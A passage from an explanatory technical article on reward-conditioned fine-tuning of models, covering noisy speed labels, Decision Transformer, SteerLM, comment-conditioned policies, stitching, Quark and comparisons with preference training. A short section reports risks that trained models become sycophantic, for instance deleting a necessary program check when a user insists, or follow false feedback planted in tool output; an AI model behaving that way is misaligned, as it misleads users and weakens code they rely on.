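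Noise of this size can reverse a ranking. For example, one rewrite might have a true speedup of 10 and measurement noise of 3.5%, while another has a true speedup of 8 and noise of 34%. If the errors follow a bell curve, the slower rewrite will measure above 12 about 7% of the time, and the faster one almost never will. Nearly all the measurements labeled as above 12 would therefore come from the slower rewrite.

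Ranking programs against each other doesn't remove the noise. Chambon, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*, reran unchanged programs on the machines that were also training the model. The programs' positions in a fixed ranking of human solutions moved by an average of 41.2 percentage points. If the ranking is divided into ten bands, a shift that large can turn a 9/10 into a 5/10. They tried to convert these timings into the ones isolated machines would give, but found no formula that worked.

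Chambon and colleagues moved the timing to separate machines and wrote tests that take longer to run. The original tests took an average of 0.088 seconds, so a delay of a few hundredths of a second could change the result. With the new setup and rankings averaged over many tests, a program's rank varied by only about 3 percentage points between repeated measurements. They used the timings for reinforcement learning, but a trainer who assigns reward labels needs equally reliable timings.

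Published collections of "fast" programs have similar weaknesses. In *Rethinking Code Performance Benchmarks for LLMs*, Le, Xu and colleagues (2026) took 1,538 tasks from four benchmarks. Each task had a standard solution and one meant to be faster, and they ran both 30 times. The second solution was faster by a statistically significant margin in only 94 tasks (6.11%).

Noise explains only some of the failures. Le and colleagues inspected 308 of the solutions that had shown no significant gain and found that 99 contained no meaningful improvement. One of them only reordered some conditions and was probably included because of a lucky timing. The other 209 contained changes that should have helped, but the tests were too small to show it. Better tests would make some of these gains measurable, but rerunning the same small tests might not.

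### Agents and lucky guesses

Luck affects language models that act as agents, just as it affects robots. A coding agent may fail because a server went down, or succeed because a website happened to have the right page. The label then depends partly on the server or the website, and the model learns to imitate or avoid actions that had little to do with the result.

Trainers can remove some of these cases by checking the logs. *Zephyrus-R1* (2026) describes filtered fine-tuning of an agent that answers questions about the weather. The researchers excluded any attempt with an infrastructure failure, even if the answer was right, but kept attempts where the agent had fixed an error in its own code. They also required at least one call to the tool the question needed, which rules out answers the agent guessed without looking at the data.

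A guess can be lucky even when nothing in the environment is random. Suppose a model picks option B on a multiple-choice question for no good reason, and B is right. Checking the answer again won't expose the guess, because it will be labeled "correct" every time. The reasoning that led to B then gets the same credit as a sound argument, even though it won't help with the next question.

*Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026) describes a partial safeguard against lucky guesses. The developers sampled four chains of reasoning for each question and favoured questions where the chains they kept agreed on the answer. Agreement makes a lucky guess less likely, but the chains would also agree if the model had a consistent bias towards B. The check also favours easier questions, because a model is more likely to answer them the same way every time.

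## How much can a model learn from a single number?

A model can learn to treat its reward labels as a scale, so that requesting a slightly higher score produces a slightly better output. In experiments, models often learn only part of the scale or ignore the label. Even if a model follows the label perfectly, a single number doesn't show which part of an output earned the reward or how the scorer weighed separate aims such as speed and correctness. Several numbers or a written comment can supply some of this information, but comments are harder to check and compare than numbers.

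### Requested and achieved scores

Researchers can test whether a model has learned a scale by requesting many different scores and checking whether the achieved scores rise with the requests, as Srivastava and colleagues did with their moon-landing agent. In the original Decision Transformer experiments, requested and achieved returns were highly correlated on every task. They nearly matched on the video game Pong and on two simulated robots, HalfCheetah and Walker. The robot data came from successive stages of another agent's training, so it included clumsy attempts as well as fairly good ones.

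Later tests were less favourable. In *Return-Aligned Decision Transformer*, Tanaka, Abe and colleagues (2024) requested seven evenly spaced returns, from near the bottom of the training data to near the top, and rescaled them to run from 0 to 100. A robot that ignored the request and always scored 50 would miss by 28.6 on average. Decision Transformer missed by 12.7 on mixed-skill data like that used in the original tests. When all the data came from a single half-trained policy, it missed by 28.5, about the same as ignoring the request.

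The type of data probably matters because a single policy makes similar choices in every attempt. Differences in return then come largely from chance, and the label depends little on the actions.

Tanaka and colleagues also found a cause inside the model. A transformer divides a fixed amount of attention among earlier tokens, and Decision Transformer gave most of it to the robot's situation and very little to the requested return. On a four-legged robot, it overshot every target and kept behaving the same way after the remaining requested return had fallen below zero.

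Their remedy adds a separate attention step that takes only the requested returns as input. It also rescales the model's representation of each situation and action according to the return requested at that moment. Across twelve robot datasets, these changes reduced the average error from 19.5 to 10.8. On HalfCheetah with data from one half-trained policy, the error barely fell, from 36.9 to 36.3.

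Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number*, requested returns across the benchmark's whole range, not just the range of the data. On HalfCheetah's mixed-skill data, Decision Transformer's error was 30.9, compared with 7.2 in the earlier test. The two studies measure error differently, but the error is probably higher because the achieved return rises with the requested return within the range of the data and flattens above it.

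With data from one half-trained policy, HalfCheetah's score barely changed across the whole range of requested scores. Decision Transformer's best score there is about 43, on a scale where an expert scores 100. A robot that always scored 43 would have an error of about 30 by Yang and Zhang's measure, close to Decision Transformer's 29.2.

Their own method reduced this to 12.4. During training, it randomly raises or lowers the requested return and uses a learned value function to check whether the chosen action became better or worse. It penalizes the model if the value moved in the wrong direction. The data therefore contained enough information to control the score, but ordinary training on return labels did not extract it.

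A high score at the top label is weak evidence that a model has learned the scale. Yang and Zhang tested two methods that push every action towards a higher estimated value. Both had much better top scores than Decision Transformer but followed the requests less closely, with average errors of 34.2 and 32.8, compared with 21.4 for Decision Transformer. PIE's results have the same limitation because they cover only requests for 10/10.

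### Scales in language models

Researchers have run fewer tests of this kind on language models. In *Rewards-in-Context*, Yang, Pan and colleagues (2024) wrote numerical rewards, rounded to one decimal place, into prompts. When they trained a model on one reward and then varied the requested reward, the achieved reward tended to rise with it, so the model probably had not learned the numbers as unrelated tags.

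Words may convey a scale better than special tokens. In *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback*, Abadal Lloret, Dhuliawala and colleagues (2024) divided a model's outputs into five toxicity bands and labelled them in words, from "very toxic" to "nontoxic". They compared this method with Quark, which marks each band with a new token. The most toxic of 25 outputs per prompt had an average toxicity of 0.082 with words and 0.148 with tokens. Quark's score came from an existing trained model, so other differences in training may have contributed to the gap.

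They trained both versions themselves for a second task, summarising Reddit posts. GPT-4 preferred summaries from the model with word labels to those from a PPO-trained model 50% of the time, compared with 36% for the model with token labels.

This seems to conflict with Wang and colleagues' finding that random strings work as well as "correct" and "incorrect", but their labels had only two values, so the model had no order to learn. With five bands, a model that already places "slightly toxic" between "nontoxic" and "toxic" has less to learn.

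A model can also learn to treat a number as a scale through reinforcement learning. The prompts in *e1* (2025) offered a certain number of points for a correct answer, and the model generally reasoned for longer and answered more accurately when the number was higher. When the reward function penalised length only slightly, the number stopped having any effect. The prompt had the same wording in both cases, so the model's response to the number depended on what training rewarded.

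### Two programs with the same score

Suppose that a scorer gives a program up to 5 points for passing tests and up to 5 for speed:

| Program | Tests passed | Points for tests | Points for speed | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 5 | 3 | 8/10 |
| B | 60% | 3 | 5 | 8/10 |

Suppose two programs both score 8/10. Program A works and is reasonably fast, while program B is very fast but gives wrong answers on 40% of the tests. If the two are equally common in the data, a model that has learned the data perfectly will write each half of the time when asked for 8/10. The user can't ask for only A, because both have the same label.

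PIE avoided this by ranking only correct programs. But its tag then had no information about correctness, which fell when users asked for 10/10.

Different robot behaviors can also earn the same return. In the HalfCheetah task, the reward is the robot's forward speed minus a penalty for effort, so a fast, wasteful run and a slower, efficient one can score the same. Yang and Zhang found that their robot ran faster when they requested a higher return, but a user can't use the return to ask for the same speed with less effort.

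A single number also doesn't show which part of the output earned it. One program might use a hash table but read its input slowly, while another reads its input quickly but compares every pair of numbers. Both might be rated 6/10, and that label would apply to every line of both programs, including the slow ones.

With enough varied data, a model can still learn which features raise the score. If programs with both improvements usually earn 10/10 and programs with neither usually earn 2/10, the model can learn to associate both improvements with high scores. But it can't separate a useful feature from a useless one if the two always appear together. If the programmers who use hash tables also use one-letter variable names, a model asked for 10/10 will probably produce both.

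Each label also carries little information. With ten equally common bands, it is about as much as the answers to three yes-or-no questions.

Scoring each step separately would give the model more information than a single number. Tayal and colleagues report that in reasoning tasks, scores for individual steps work substantially better than a score for the final result because they help locate the error. Such scores take a lot of work to collect, and in some fields it isn't clear what makes an intermediate step correct. For program speed, a profiler (a tool that measures how long each part of a program takes) could supply them with less work.

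### Several numbers at once

Another option is to give each aim its own number. Program A's label would then be "tests: 5, speed: 3" and program B's "tests: 3, speed: 5". A user could ask for 5 on both, although such programs may be rare in the data.

SteerLM, introduced in 2023, works this way. *HelpSteer* (2023) describes first training a model on human ratings to predict attributes of a response, such as its helpfulness. This model then labels a larger collection of responses, and a second model learns to generate responses given their labels. The version in *HelpSteer* used nine attributes rated from 0 to 4, with a 13-billion-parameter model to predict them and a 70-billion-parameter model to generate responses.

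Abadal Lloret and colleagues tested an adapted version of SteerLM, which labelled chatbot responses with strings such as "harmful:0,helpful:2", against labels written as phrases, such as "Harmless and very helpful". They used the same judge for both. With the phrases, the number of responses in the best category rose by 49% and the number of harmful ones halved. With the numbers, harm also fell, but it fell because the model became less helpful, for example by refusing to answer.

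A weakness of SteerLM is that its training doesn't check whether responses have the requested attributes. *HelpSteer2* (2024) describes a second version that does. The trained model writes several responses to each prompt, and an additional loss moves its probabilities for them towards those given by Bayes' rule. Ordinary training on labelled data has the same target, but this version approaches it using the model's own outputs.

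*Rewards-in-Context* focuses more on trade-offs between rewards. After training on labelled data, the model writes new responses to requests for the highest value of every reward except one, which varies at random. Yang, Pan and colleagues discard responses below the 70th percentile on every reward. They relabel the rest with the rewards actually earned, then train the model again on these and the best of the original data.

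The user gives each reward a weight for how much it matters, and a formula converts the weights into the reward values to request. With two rewards, the formula requests the maximum for any reward with a weight of at least one half. If the weights are 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for harmlessness, it requests maximum helpfulness and harmlessness 60% of the way up its range. This worked better than requesting 70% and 30% of the ranges, probably because it doesn't give up helpfulness unnecessarily.

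On chatbot responses and summaries, the method reached better combinations of rewards than multi-objective reinforcement learning, as measured by the same reward models that had supplied the labels. It took 153.2 GPU hours with two rounds of new responses, compared with 1,477.1 for reinforcement learning. The larger figure covers five models, one for each choice of weights, so a user who needs only one set of weights would save about half of the computing time.

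*Steerable by Design* (2026) moves labels to an earlier stage, giving the model signals about features of the text during pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. The later fine-tuning data includes responses steered in random directions. The conversation alone doesn't reveal the direction, so the signal is more useful for predicting the response.

### Written comments as labels

Luo and colleagues replace the number with a written comment. They point out that a response described as "redundant but correct" and one described as "compact but has many typos" might both score 0.8. Using the comments as labels preserves the difference between them. A user might then combine the good qualities by asking for a response that is correct, compact and free of typos.

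They call the resulting model a feedback-conditional policy. Its target is

π(y | x, c) ∝ p(y | x) × p(c | x, y)

where y is the response and c is the comment. This is Bayes' rule again, with the comment as the label and the original model's responses as the data. A trainer usually can't calculate how likely a person was to write a particular comment, but supervised training needs only examples of responses with their comments.

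In the first, offline stage, Luo and colleagues had Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, write eight answers to each problem in a large maths collection. They dropped problems where the answers were all right or all wrong, and kept one correct and one incorrect answer to each of the others. GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, commented on these answers and scored them from 0 to 10. They then trained the Qwen model to write each answer when given the comment followed by the problem.

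The second stage, online bootstrapping, is a relabelling loop:

1. Choose a comment from a pool of positive ones and place it before a new problem.
2. Have the model write four answers.
3. Have GPT-5-nano write a new comment on each answer.
4. Train the model on each answer with its new comment, whether or not it matches the one requested.

The table compares average accuracy on five maths tests and three general reasoning tests. Filtered fine-tuning kept only the correct answers. GRPO used GPT-5-nano's scores as rewards.

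| Training | Maths | General reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0% | 38.7% |
| Filtered fine-tuning | 30.4% | 44.6% |
| Comments, offline stage only | 28.8% | 43.5% |
| GRPO | 38.4% | 43.9% |
| Filtered fine-tuning, then GRPO | 37.1% | 47.5% |
| Comments, both stages | 38.7% | 47.8% |

The offline stage did slightly worse than filtered fine-tuning, and both stages together roughly tied with the best version of GRPO. On maths, the offline stage added only 1.8 percentage points, while bootstrapping added 9.9. Most of the improvement therefore came from training on new answers, which GRPO also does.

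The experiment doesn't show that comments are better labels than numbers, because the researchers didn't run the same two stages with GPT-5-nano's scores as labels. The lead over GRPO in maths is also only 0.3 points, while changing how often the model updated between rounds moved its accuracy by 3.4 points.

GPT-5-nano's instructions for the summary comment allowed general descriptions such as "clear" or "incomplete" but prohibited saying where an answer went wrong. The comments therefore resembled SteerLM's attributes written in words, and the study does not show whether a model would learn more from a comment that identified the faulty step.

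### What the model did with different comments

The model's accuracy depended strongly on the comment it was given. On the 500 maths problems in MATH500, it answered 68.5% correctly after a fully positive comment, 61.1% after a comment calling the solution correct but verbose, and 17.1% after a fully negative one. The original model scored 63.8%. After training that included wrong answers, the model could still answer well on request, but it would also answer badly when asked to. Yang, Pan and colleagues warn that malicious users could exploit this by requesting harmful responses.

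The comments also affected the style of the answers. After a comment that described an answer as "correct and clear" but with unnecessary code, 74.3% of answers contained code, compared with 22.7% after the fully positive comment. But accuracy fell to 53.9%, even though the comment called the answer correct. The model may have learned that answers with code were more often wrong.

Requests for brevity caused a more serious failure. When the positive comments included praise for conciseness, the model wrote shorter answers. GPT-5-nano praised those answers for being concise, and training on that praise made the next answers shorter still. The training loss also became unstable. Luo and colleagues removed comments about length, and the answers then grew steadily longer.

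How well the comments were written made only a modest difference. In a smaller comparison, average maths accuracy rose from the original 27.0% to 35.3% with comments in the style of a professional reviewer, and to 32.8% with casual remarks in the style of an ordinary user. But the comments were useful only as labels. When the researchers trained a model to write the comments instead of the answers, its accuracy dropped to 9.1%.

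### The case for plain numbers

A number takes little effort to produce. PIE could time millions of program runs automatically, whereas a written comment on each would have required a person or another model. Tayal and colleagues argue that reducing a judgement to one number loses the explanation, but that the ease of collecting such judgements from language models increasingly justifies the loss.

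Numbers are also easier to check than comments. Anyone with the program and the test machine can repeat a timing, and averaging several timings reduces the error. When two comments contradict each other, someone has to decide which is right.

Finally, numbers can be ranked, so it is clear which label to request, whereas comments have no obvious maximum. Luo and colleagues used GPT-5-nano's numerical scores to decide which comments were positive enough to request, so their method still depended on a scalar.

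Comments repeat even less often than exact scores. A comment may appear with only one output, and a model that fitted the data exactly would reproduce that output whenever it saw the comment. To generalize, a model has to treat "clear and correct" and "accurate and easy to follow" as nearly the same request. Language models are good at this, but Tayal and colleagues note that there are no formal guarantees for when learning from written feedback works.

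### When the critic is wrong

A mistaken comment can do harm during training or afterwards. If a critic praises wrong answers during training, the model learns to produce wrong answers when a user asks for good ones. Abadal Lloret and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write unrestricted comments on summaries, but its comments on the same summary sometimes contradicted each other. After six rounds of training on these comments, the model's summaries were no better than before. GPT-3.5 was more consistent when limited to a fixed set of phrases, and training on those phrases improved the summaries.

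The critic's mistakes matter most on hard problems. Suppose it labels 95% of correct answers "correct", but also 10% of wrong ones. If half of the model's answers are right, about 90% of those labelled "correct" are right. If only 5% of the model's answers are right, the figure falls to a third, because the critic has many more wrong answers to mislabel.

A model that has learned to satisfy comments may follow any criticism it receives. If a user insists that a necessary check in a program is redundant, the model may remove it. Tayal and colleagues warn that even well-meant but incorrect feedback can make models sycophantic, meaning that they agree with people instead of correcting them. Someone could also plant false feedback, for example in the output of a tool that an agent uses.

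Luo and colleagues reduced the risk during training by showing GPT-5-nano the correct final answer to each problem. This is possible in maths, but many tasks where written feedback seems most useful, such as judging an essay, have no answer key.

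## Can it produce better outputs than its training data?

Reward-conditioned models usually beat the average of their training data. They are much less reliable at combining the good parts of different examples, and they tend to fail when asked for a reward far above any in the data. A relabelling loop can improve a model further. The model generates new outputs, the trainer scores and labels them, and the model trains on the results.

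The evidence is strongest that reward-conditioned models can beat the average of their training data. Models trained on random attempts at the key-and-door puzzle succeeded far more often than random play did, and Russo proved that exact conditioning never lowers the success rate.

Beating the best training example is harder. When scores are exact, a perfectly trained model asked for 10/10 writes only programs that have that score in the training data. To write a faster program than any of those, it has to generalise, either by combining techniques from different programs or by continuing a trend beyond the fastest example.

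### Joining two half-good trips

Suppose two roads lead from a start to a bridge, and two more lead from the bridge to a finish. On each half, the good road earns 5 points and the bad road earns 1. The data contains two trips. One driver took the good road and then the bad one, and the other took the bad road and then the good one, so both earned 6. The best route takes both good roads and earns 10. Neither driver took that route, but each of its roads appears in the data.

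Researchers call the ability to assemble such a route "stitching". Dynamic programming stitches by working backwards. The most that anyone earned after the bridge was 5, so the bridge is worth 5. Taking the good road to the bridge is therefore worth 5 + 5 = 10, compared with 1 + 5 = 6 for the bad road.

Return conditioning has no such step. Both trips have the label 6 at the start, so a model asked for 6 may take either road. If it takes the good one, the software subtracts the 5 points earned and sets the target to 1 at the bridge. The only driver who earned 1 from there took the bad road, so the model takes it too and repeats the first trip. If the user asks for 10, a label that never appeared in training, nothing in the data determines what the model will do.

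Ghugare, Geist and colleagues (2024), in *Closing the Gap between TD Learning and Supervised Learning*, studied the same problem with destinations as labels. Some recorded trips might go from a station to a crossroads and others from the crossroads to a beach, but none from the station to the beach. They proved that unlimited data doesn't necessarily fix this. If none of the policies that collected the data ever goes from the station to the beach, that pair stays missing however many trips the data contains. The usual guarantees for supervised learning don't cover this case, because they assume that test cases come from the same distribution as the training data.

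Supervised methods had seemed able to stitch in earlier results on D4RL, a standard collection of robot and maze data. Ghugare and colleagues found that most of the start and goal positions paired in its maze tests already appeared together in the training data. They collected new data for six mazes, with each policy confined to its own region, and tested routes between regions. Decision Transformer struggled, as did RvS, a simpler network that also takes the desired outcome as an input. Training Decision Transformer on ten times as much data barely helped, and adding layers made no difference.

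Their remedy changes some of the labels. For a trip that ended at the crossroads, the software searches for another trip that passed nearby, picks a place that trip reached later, and labels it as the first trip's destination. This gives the model an example of leaving the station to reach the beach. Relabeling improved both methods on five of the six mazes.

The new labels also helped RvS in a task with returns as labels, where a player earns one point for each of two keys. Each recorded policy collected only one key, and the target return at test time was 2. However, the relabeling method needs a way to measure how close situations are to each other, and for many tasks no good measure exists.

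Larger networks may help more when an agent estimates values. In *Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?*, Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues (2025) trained agents to move boxes between neighbouring quarters of a board, then tested them on moving boxes to the diagonally opposite quarter. Dynamic programming methods stitched slightly better than methods that learn only from complete returns, but network size mattered much more than the choice of method. Performance fell quickly as the number of boxes grew. These agents collected their own data and chose actions by estimated value, so the result may not apply to a model trained once on reward labels.

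Unlike routes on a map, two programs that begin differently can never reach the same state, because a language model's state is the whole text so far. Suppose one program has a fast algorithm but reads its input slowly, and another reads its input quickly but has a slow algorithm. Even dynamic programming over the recorded texts couldn't combine their strengths. To combine them, the model must have learned that the two improvements are separate and work together.

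In PIE, the tagged model's best programs beat the programmers' own improvements, but the study didn't check whether those programs combined techniques from different training pairs. A language model that has read a lot of code may well have learned to do this.

### Asking for the best return at every step

*How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) introduces R²CSL, which keeps the ordinary training and changes only the requested returns. At every step, the requested return is the highest that any recorded attempt earned from that situation onwards, rather than the initial target minus the points already earned.

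On the map, the requested reward at the start is still 6, so the model takes either road. At the bridge the requested reward is 5, which only the good road has produced, so the model takes it. The model scores 10 half the time and 6 the other half, for an average of 8 instead of 6. The average is below 10 because both roads out of the start have the same label.

Liu and colleagues proved that in general this policy does at least as well as any policy whose requests follow the subtraction rule. They also proved that a version that considers more steps at once can find the best policy the data supports, a guarantee that only dynamic programming had before.

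When there are too many situations to list, R²CSL has to estimate the highest return. It can use quantile regression, which fits a value that a chosen fraction of recorded returns fall below. That fraction has to match the data. In a simple maze where 10% of the recorded trips reached the goal, a fraction of 0.95 led to stitching and 0.85 did not. When only 1% of the trips were useful, the fraction had to be 0.99. A high fraction also brings back the problem of luck, because in a game of chance the highest recorded return may be one that nobody can repeat.

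The table adds up scores on nine D4RL robot datasets. An expert would score about 100 on each, or 900 in total.

| Method | Total score |
|---|---|
| RvS, best single request level | 523.7 |
| RvS with R²CSL requests | 601.9 |
| Decision Transformer | 672.6 |
| Decision Transformer with R²CSL requests | 687.8 |
| QT, which also estimates action values | 808.2 |

Much of the gain for RvS may come from avoiding bad requests rather than from stitching. Liu and colleagues tested RvS with three fixed request levels. Choosing the best one for each dataset would give a total of 587.2, enough to account for about four fifths of the improvement. Decision Transformer gained only about 2%, and QT remained well ahead.

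The method also barely helped in larger mazes. In two medium-sized mazes, a four-legged robot averaged 0.5 or less out of 100 with R²CSL requests and 0.2 or less with plain RvS.

### Requests above the training range

The same experiments show what happens when a user requests too high a score. In this table, the requests are on a scale where random behaviour scores 0 and an expert scores 100, and the other numbers are the scores RvS achieved.

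| Robot and training data | Request 70 | Request 90 | Request 110 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, half-trained policy | 43.1 | 36.8 | 25.5 |
| Hopper, half-trained policy | 52.1 | 47.9 | 38.5 |
| HalfCheetah, half-trained and expert | 85.5 | 91.0 | 91.1 |
| Hopper, half-trained and expert | 65.0 | 96.2 | 106.5 |

Asking for slightly more than an expert's score did not hurt performance when the data included expert attempts, but higher requests made both robots perform worse when the data came only from a half-trained policy. Even a request for a score of 70 was probably higher than most scores in that data, and the requests for 90 and 110 exceeded them by more.

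Training data quickly becomes scarce near the top of the reward range. If the rewards of 100,000 recorded outputs follow a bell curve, about 135 outputs lie more than three standard deviations above the mean, about three lie more than four above it, and probably none lie more than five above it. Raising the target reward therefore pushes the model more strongly towards high-reward outputs, but the model has less evidence about what such outputs look like.

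This trade-off matters in offline design optimisation, where a designer has an archive of scored designs, such as proteins, and wants one that scores higher than any of them. The most detailed theory concerns diffusion models, which generate an output by starting from random noise and removing it in steps. Yuan, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Reward-Directed Conditional Diffusion*, trained a reward predictor on a small scored dataset, used it to label a much larger one, and trained a diffusion model on the labels. They proved that the gap between the requested reward and the average reward achieved is at most the sum of three parts:

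- the error in the reward predictor
- the error in what the diffusion model has learned about plausible outputs
- the reward lost when it produces implausible outputs, such as a protein that falls apart

In a simplified case, the limit on the second part grows in proportion to the request up to a threshold, and with the square of the request beyond it. The limit is also inversely proportional to the sixth root of the number of training examples, so halving it takes 64 times as many examples.

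A simulation showed the same pattern. Each example had 64 measurements that depended on 16 underlying factors. The achieved reward rose almost in step with the requested reward when requests were small, then started to fall as requests grew and the outputs moved away from the plausible range.

Yuan and colleagues also tested image generation with Stable Diffusion, using a reward that happened to favour colourful natural scenes. Higher reward targets made the images more colourful but eventually damaged their quality, and the predicted reward increasingly exceeded the true reward. They used the reward predictor to steer an existing image model instead of training the model on reward labels, so the test is only indirect evidence about reward conditioning.

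The trade-off remains even without a predictor. *Unveil Conditional Diffusion Models with Classifier-free Guidance* (2024) analyses diffusion models trained directly on outputs and their rewards, and its bound on the shortfall still depends on how far the requested outputs are from the data.

With band labels, a user can't ask for a score above the training range, because 10/10 is the highest label. The trainer instead has to add better outputs to the data, so that 10/10 represents higher quality.

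### Quark's relabelling loop

Kumar and colleagues were already repeating the cycle of acting, relabelling and training in 2019. Lu, Welleck and colleagues (2022), in *Quark*, adapted the idea to language models and used it to make GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, write less toxic text. The loop works as follows:

1. The model continues 85,000 prompts that tend to provoke toxic text, and an automatic service scores each continuation from 0 (toxic) to 1 (harmless).
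2. Software sorts all the continuations by score and cuts the list into five equal bands, each with its own reward token.
3. The model trains on continuations from all five bands, with the matching token in front of each.
4. The model writes new continuations with the top token in its prompt, and these join the collection.
5. The software sorts the enlarged collection again, and the cycle repeats.

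For a continuation y of a prompt x in the band ℓ, training maximises

log π(y | x, ℓ) − β × Σₜ KL(p₀ ‖ π)

where p₀ and π are the next-token distributions of the original model and the model in training. The second term is a penalty for drifting away from the original model, and β was 0.05. KL divergence in this direction is large when the new model gives very little probability to words that the original would often use.

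The table shows results on 10,000 test prompts, with 25 continuations for each. The first column gives the chance that at least one of the 25 is toxic. Perplexity measures how poorly a larger GPT-2 model predicts the text, so lower values suggest more fluent writing.

| Model | Any toxic continuation | Average toxicity of the worst | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 52.0% | 0.527 | 11.31 |
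| PPO | 4.4% | 0.218 | 14.27 |
| Quark | 3.5% | 0.196 | 12.47 |

On story-writing prompts, which neither method had trained on, the chance of toxic output was 1.8% for Quark and 4.8% for PPO. The service that supplied the rewards also scored these results. Human raters saw less of a difference. On the first set of prompts, they judged each method less toxic than the other 12% of the time. On the story prompts, they judged Quark less toxic 15% of the time and PPO 8%.

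The loop also worked for other rewards. When Lu and colleagues rewarded positive sentiment, 46.6% of continuations of negative prompts were positive, compared with 43.1% for PPO and none for GPT-2. Rewarding variety cut the share of repeated word pairs from 69.2% to 39.9%. A training loss that penalises repetition directly cut it to 24.1%, and combining the two methods cut it to 18.8%.

### What the new samples added

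Lu and colleagues also ran the loop with new continuations from the original GPT-2 instead of the improving model. This produced toxic continuations on validation prompts with a probability of 18.3%, compared with 3.5% for the full method. Training on labelled text from the original model therefore reduced toxicity a good deal, but sampling from the improved model removed about four fifths of the remaining toxicity. Luo and colleagues' model also gained most of its accuracy in maths from new answers.

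The reward token the model received when generating text affected how toxic that text was. With the top reward token, as in the full method, the average toxicity of the worst continuation was 0.194. With a random reward token, it was 0.286, almost as high as the original model's 0.291.

The penalty made less difference. Removing it lowered the chance of toxic text from 3.5% to 3.1% and raised perplexity from 12.72 to 13.29. Using more bands reduced toxicity further but made the text slightly less fluent, because the top band became more selective.

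Toxicity fell in every reward band during training, including the lowest. The bands are ranks within the collection, so the token for the top band represented better text each time the collection improved. The training loop can therefore produce better text than the original data using only reward tokens the model has already seen.

### Further rounds with the three programs

In the three-program example, suppose that the trainer samples new programs from the conditioned model, labels them by the same standard and trains again. Exact conditioning gives these results:

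| Round | A | B | C | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 60.0% | 30.0% | 10.0% | 18.0% |
| 1 | 16.7% | 33.3% | 50.0% | 52.5% |
| 2 | 1.6% | 12.7% | 85.7% | 79.8% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 3.2% | 96.7% | 87.7% |
| 4 | 0.0% | 0.7% | 99.3% | 89.5% |

Each round multiplies a program's probability by its chance of earning the top label, then rescales. After n rounds, the probability is proportional to

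p(y) × p(top | y)ⁿ

Success approaches 90%, the rate for program C, but can't exceed it. Two rounds produce the same mix as contrasting labels during generation with w = 2. In practice the results could differ, because contrast amplifies any mistakes in one model's estimates, while a second round scores new programs.

No number of rounds will produce a program whose probability is zero. A language model gives every text some probability, but if that probability is very small, the text may never be sampled. Suppose a fourth program, D, always earns the top label but makes up only one in a million of the original programs. After two rounds its probability is about 1 in 95,000. If the trainer samples 10,000 programs for the next round, there is only about a 10% chance that D appears. With unlimited samples D would eventually overtake C, but its probability relative to C's grows by only 11% per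 round, so catching up would take about 110 rounds.

Russo raises the same concern about repeated success conditioning. Nothing forces the policy to explore, so progress could stall.

Labels based on rank also become unreliable once nearly every new program is C, because the differences in measured speed are then mostly timing error. A fixed threshold, such as a speedup of at least 100, avoids this problem, but the label stops being informative when every program meets the threshold.

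### When repeated rounds converge

Whether upside-down reinforcement learning can produce better outputs than its training data depends mainly on whether the environment involves chance. Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues (2022) proved in *Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning Can Diverge in Stochastic Environments With Episodic Resets* that repeated rounds don't always lead to the best policy, even with unlimited data and perfect training. Their counterexamples cover a wide class of environments with random events.

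This is consistent with Russo's result that exact rounds never make a policy worse, because Russo considers one fixed definition of success. In the upside-down version, an agent pursues many goals and relabels each attempt with the goal it reached. If an action taken for one goal leads to another by luck, it then counts as an example of how to reach the second. Pooling the data lowered the reward in Eysenbach and colleagues' two-task example for a similar reason.

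*On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning* (Štrupl, Szehr and colleagues, 2025) points out that the problem disappears if the agent trains only on attempts that reached their intended goal. The method then becomes reward-weighted regression, an older algorithm that converges to the best policy when samples are unlimited. But the agent can no longer learn from its misses, which was the original appeal of relabelling.

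They also proved that the full method, misses included, converges to the best policy if nothing in the environment is random. If the environment is only slightly random, the policy is close to the best after any fixed number of rounds. They could prove that it stays close over endless rounds only under extra conditions, such as there being a single best action in every situation that matters. In some environments where chance plays a larger part, a tiny change in the probabilities can cause a large jump in how often the agent reaches its goals.

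Adding some random behaviour in every round makes the theory apply more generally. For instance, the trainer could make each new policy choose uniformly at random 10% of the time. The policy then stays close to a predictable limit in any slightly random environment, but that limit is no longer the best policy. If there are four actions and only one is best, the agent can choose it at most 92.5% of the time.

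Generating text involves no randomness outside the model, so with exact scoring a relabelling loop falls under the favourable case. But the proofs assume unlimited samples, which would include even program D in every round. A trainer who can sample only 10,000 programs per round has to find D another way, such as by adding a human-written example to the data.

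## How does it compare with filtering, preference training and reinforcement learning?

Reward-conditioned fine-tuning is simpler than reinforcement learning, and it learns from poor outputs that filtering discards. When a trainer can easily score new outputs, reinforcement learning usually gives better results, because the model can find outputs that no existing dataset contains. The main 2026 work on training models to write fast programs therefore uses reinforcement learning. Training on reward labels can also prepare a model for reinforcement learning. In one experiment on tool use, a model that first learned from labelled successes and failures reached 85% after reinforcement learning, compared with 49% for a model that first learned from successes alone.

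### What each method does with a slow program

Suppose one correct program finds a duplicate in a list in 8 seconds and another does it in 0.02 seconds. Filtered fine-tuning discards the slow program, while reward-conditioned fine-tuning trains the model to write it after the label 1/10. The loss does not directly lower the slow program's probability after the label 10/10.

Preference training uses the two programs as a pair. The most common version, direct preference optimization (DPO), has the loss

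−log σ(β × [log(π(fast)/π₀(fast)) − log(π(slow)/π₀(slow))])

where π is the model in training, π₀ is a frozen copy of the original, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss starts at 0.69 and falls as the fast program gains on the slow one. With β at 0.6, doubling the fast program's probability and halving the slow one's reduces the loss to 0.36. But halving the fast program's probability and cutting the slow one's to an eighth gives the same loss, because only the gap between them counts. Preference training can therefore make good programs rarer, as long as it makes bad ones rarer still.

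In reinforcement learning, the slow program matters only if the model writes it. GRPO has the model write a group of programs for the same task and computes each one's advantage as

(reward − group average) / group standard deviation

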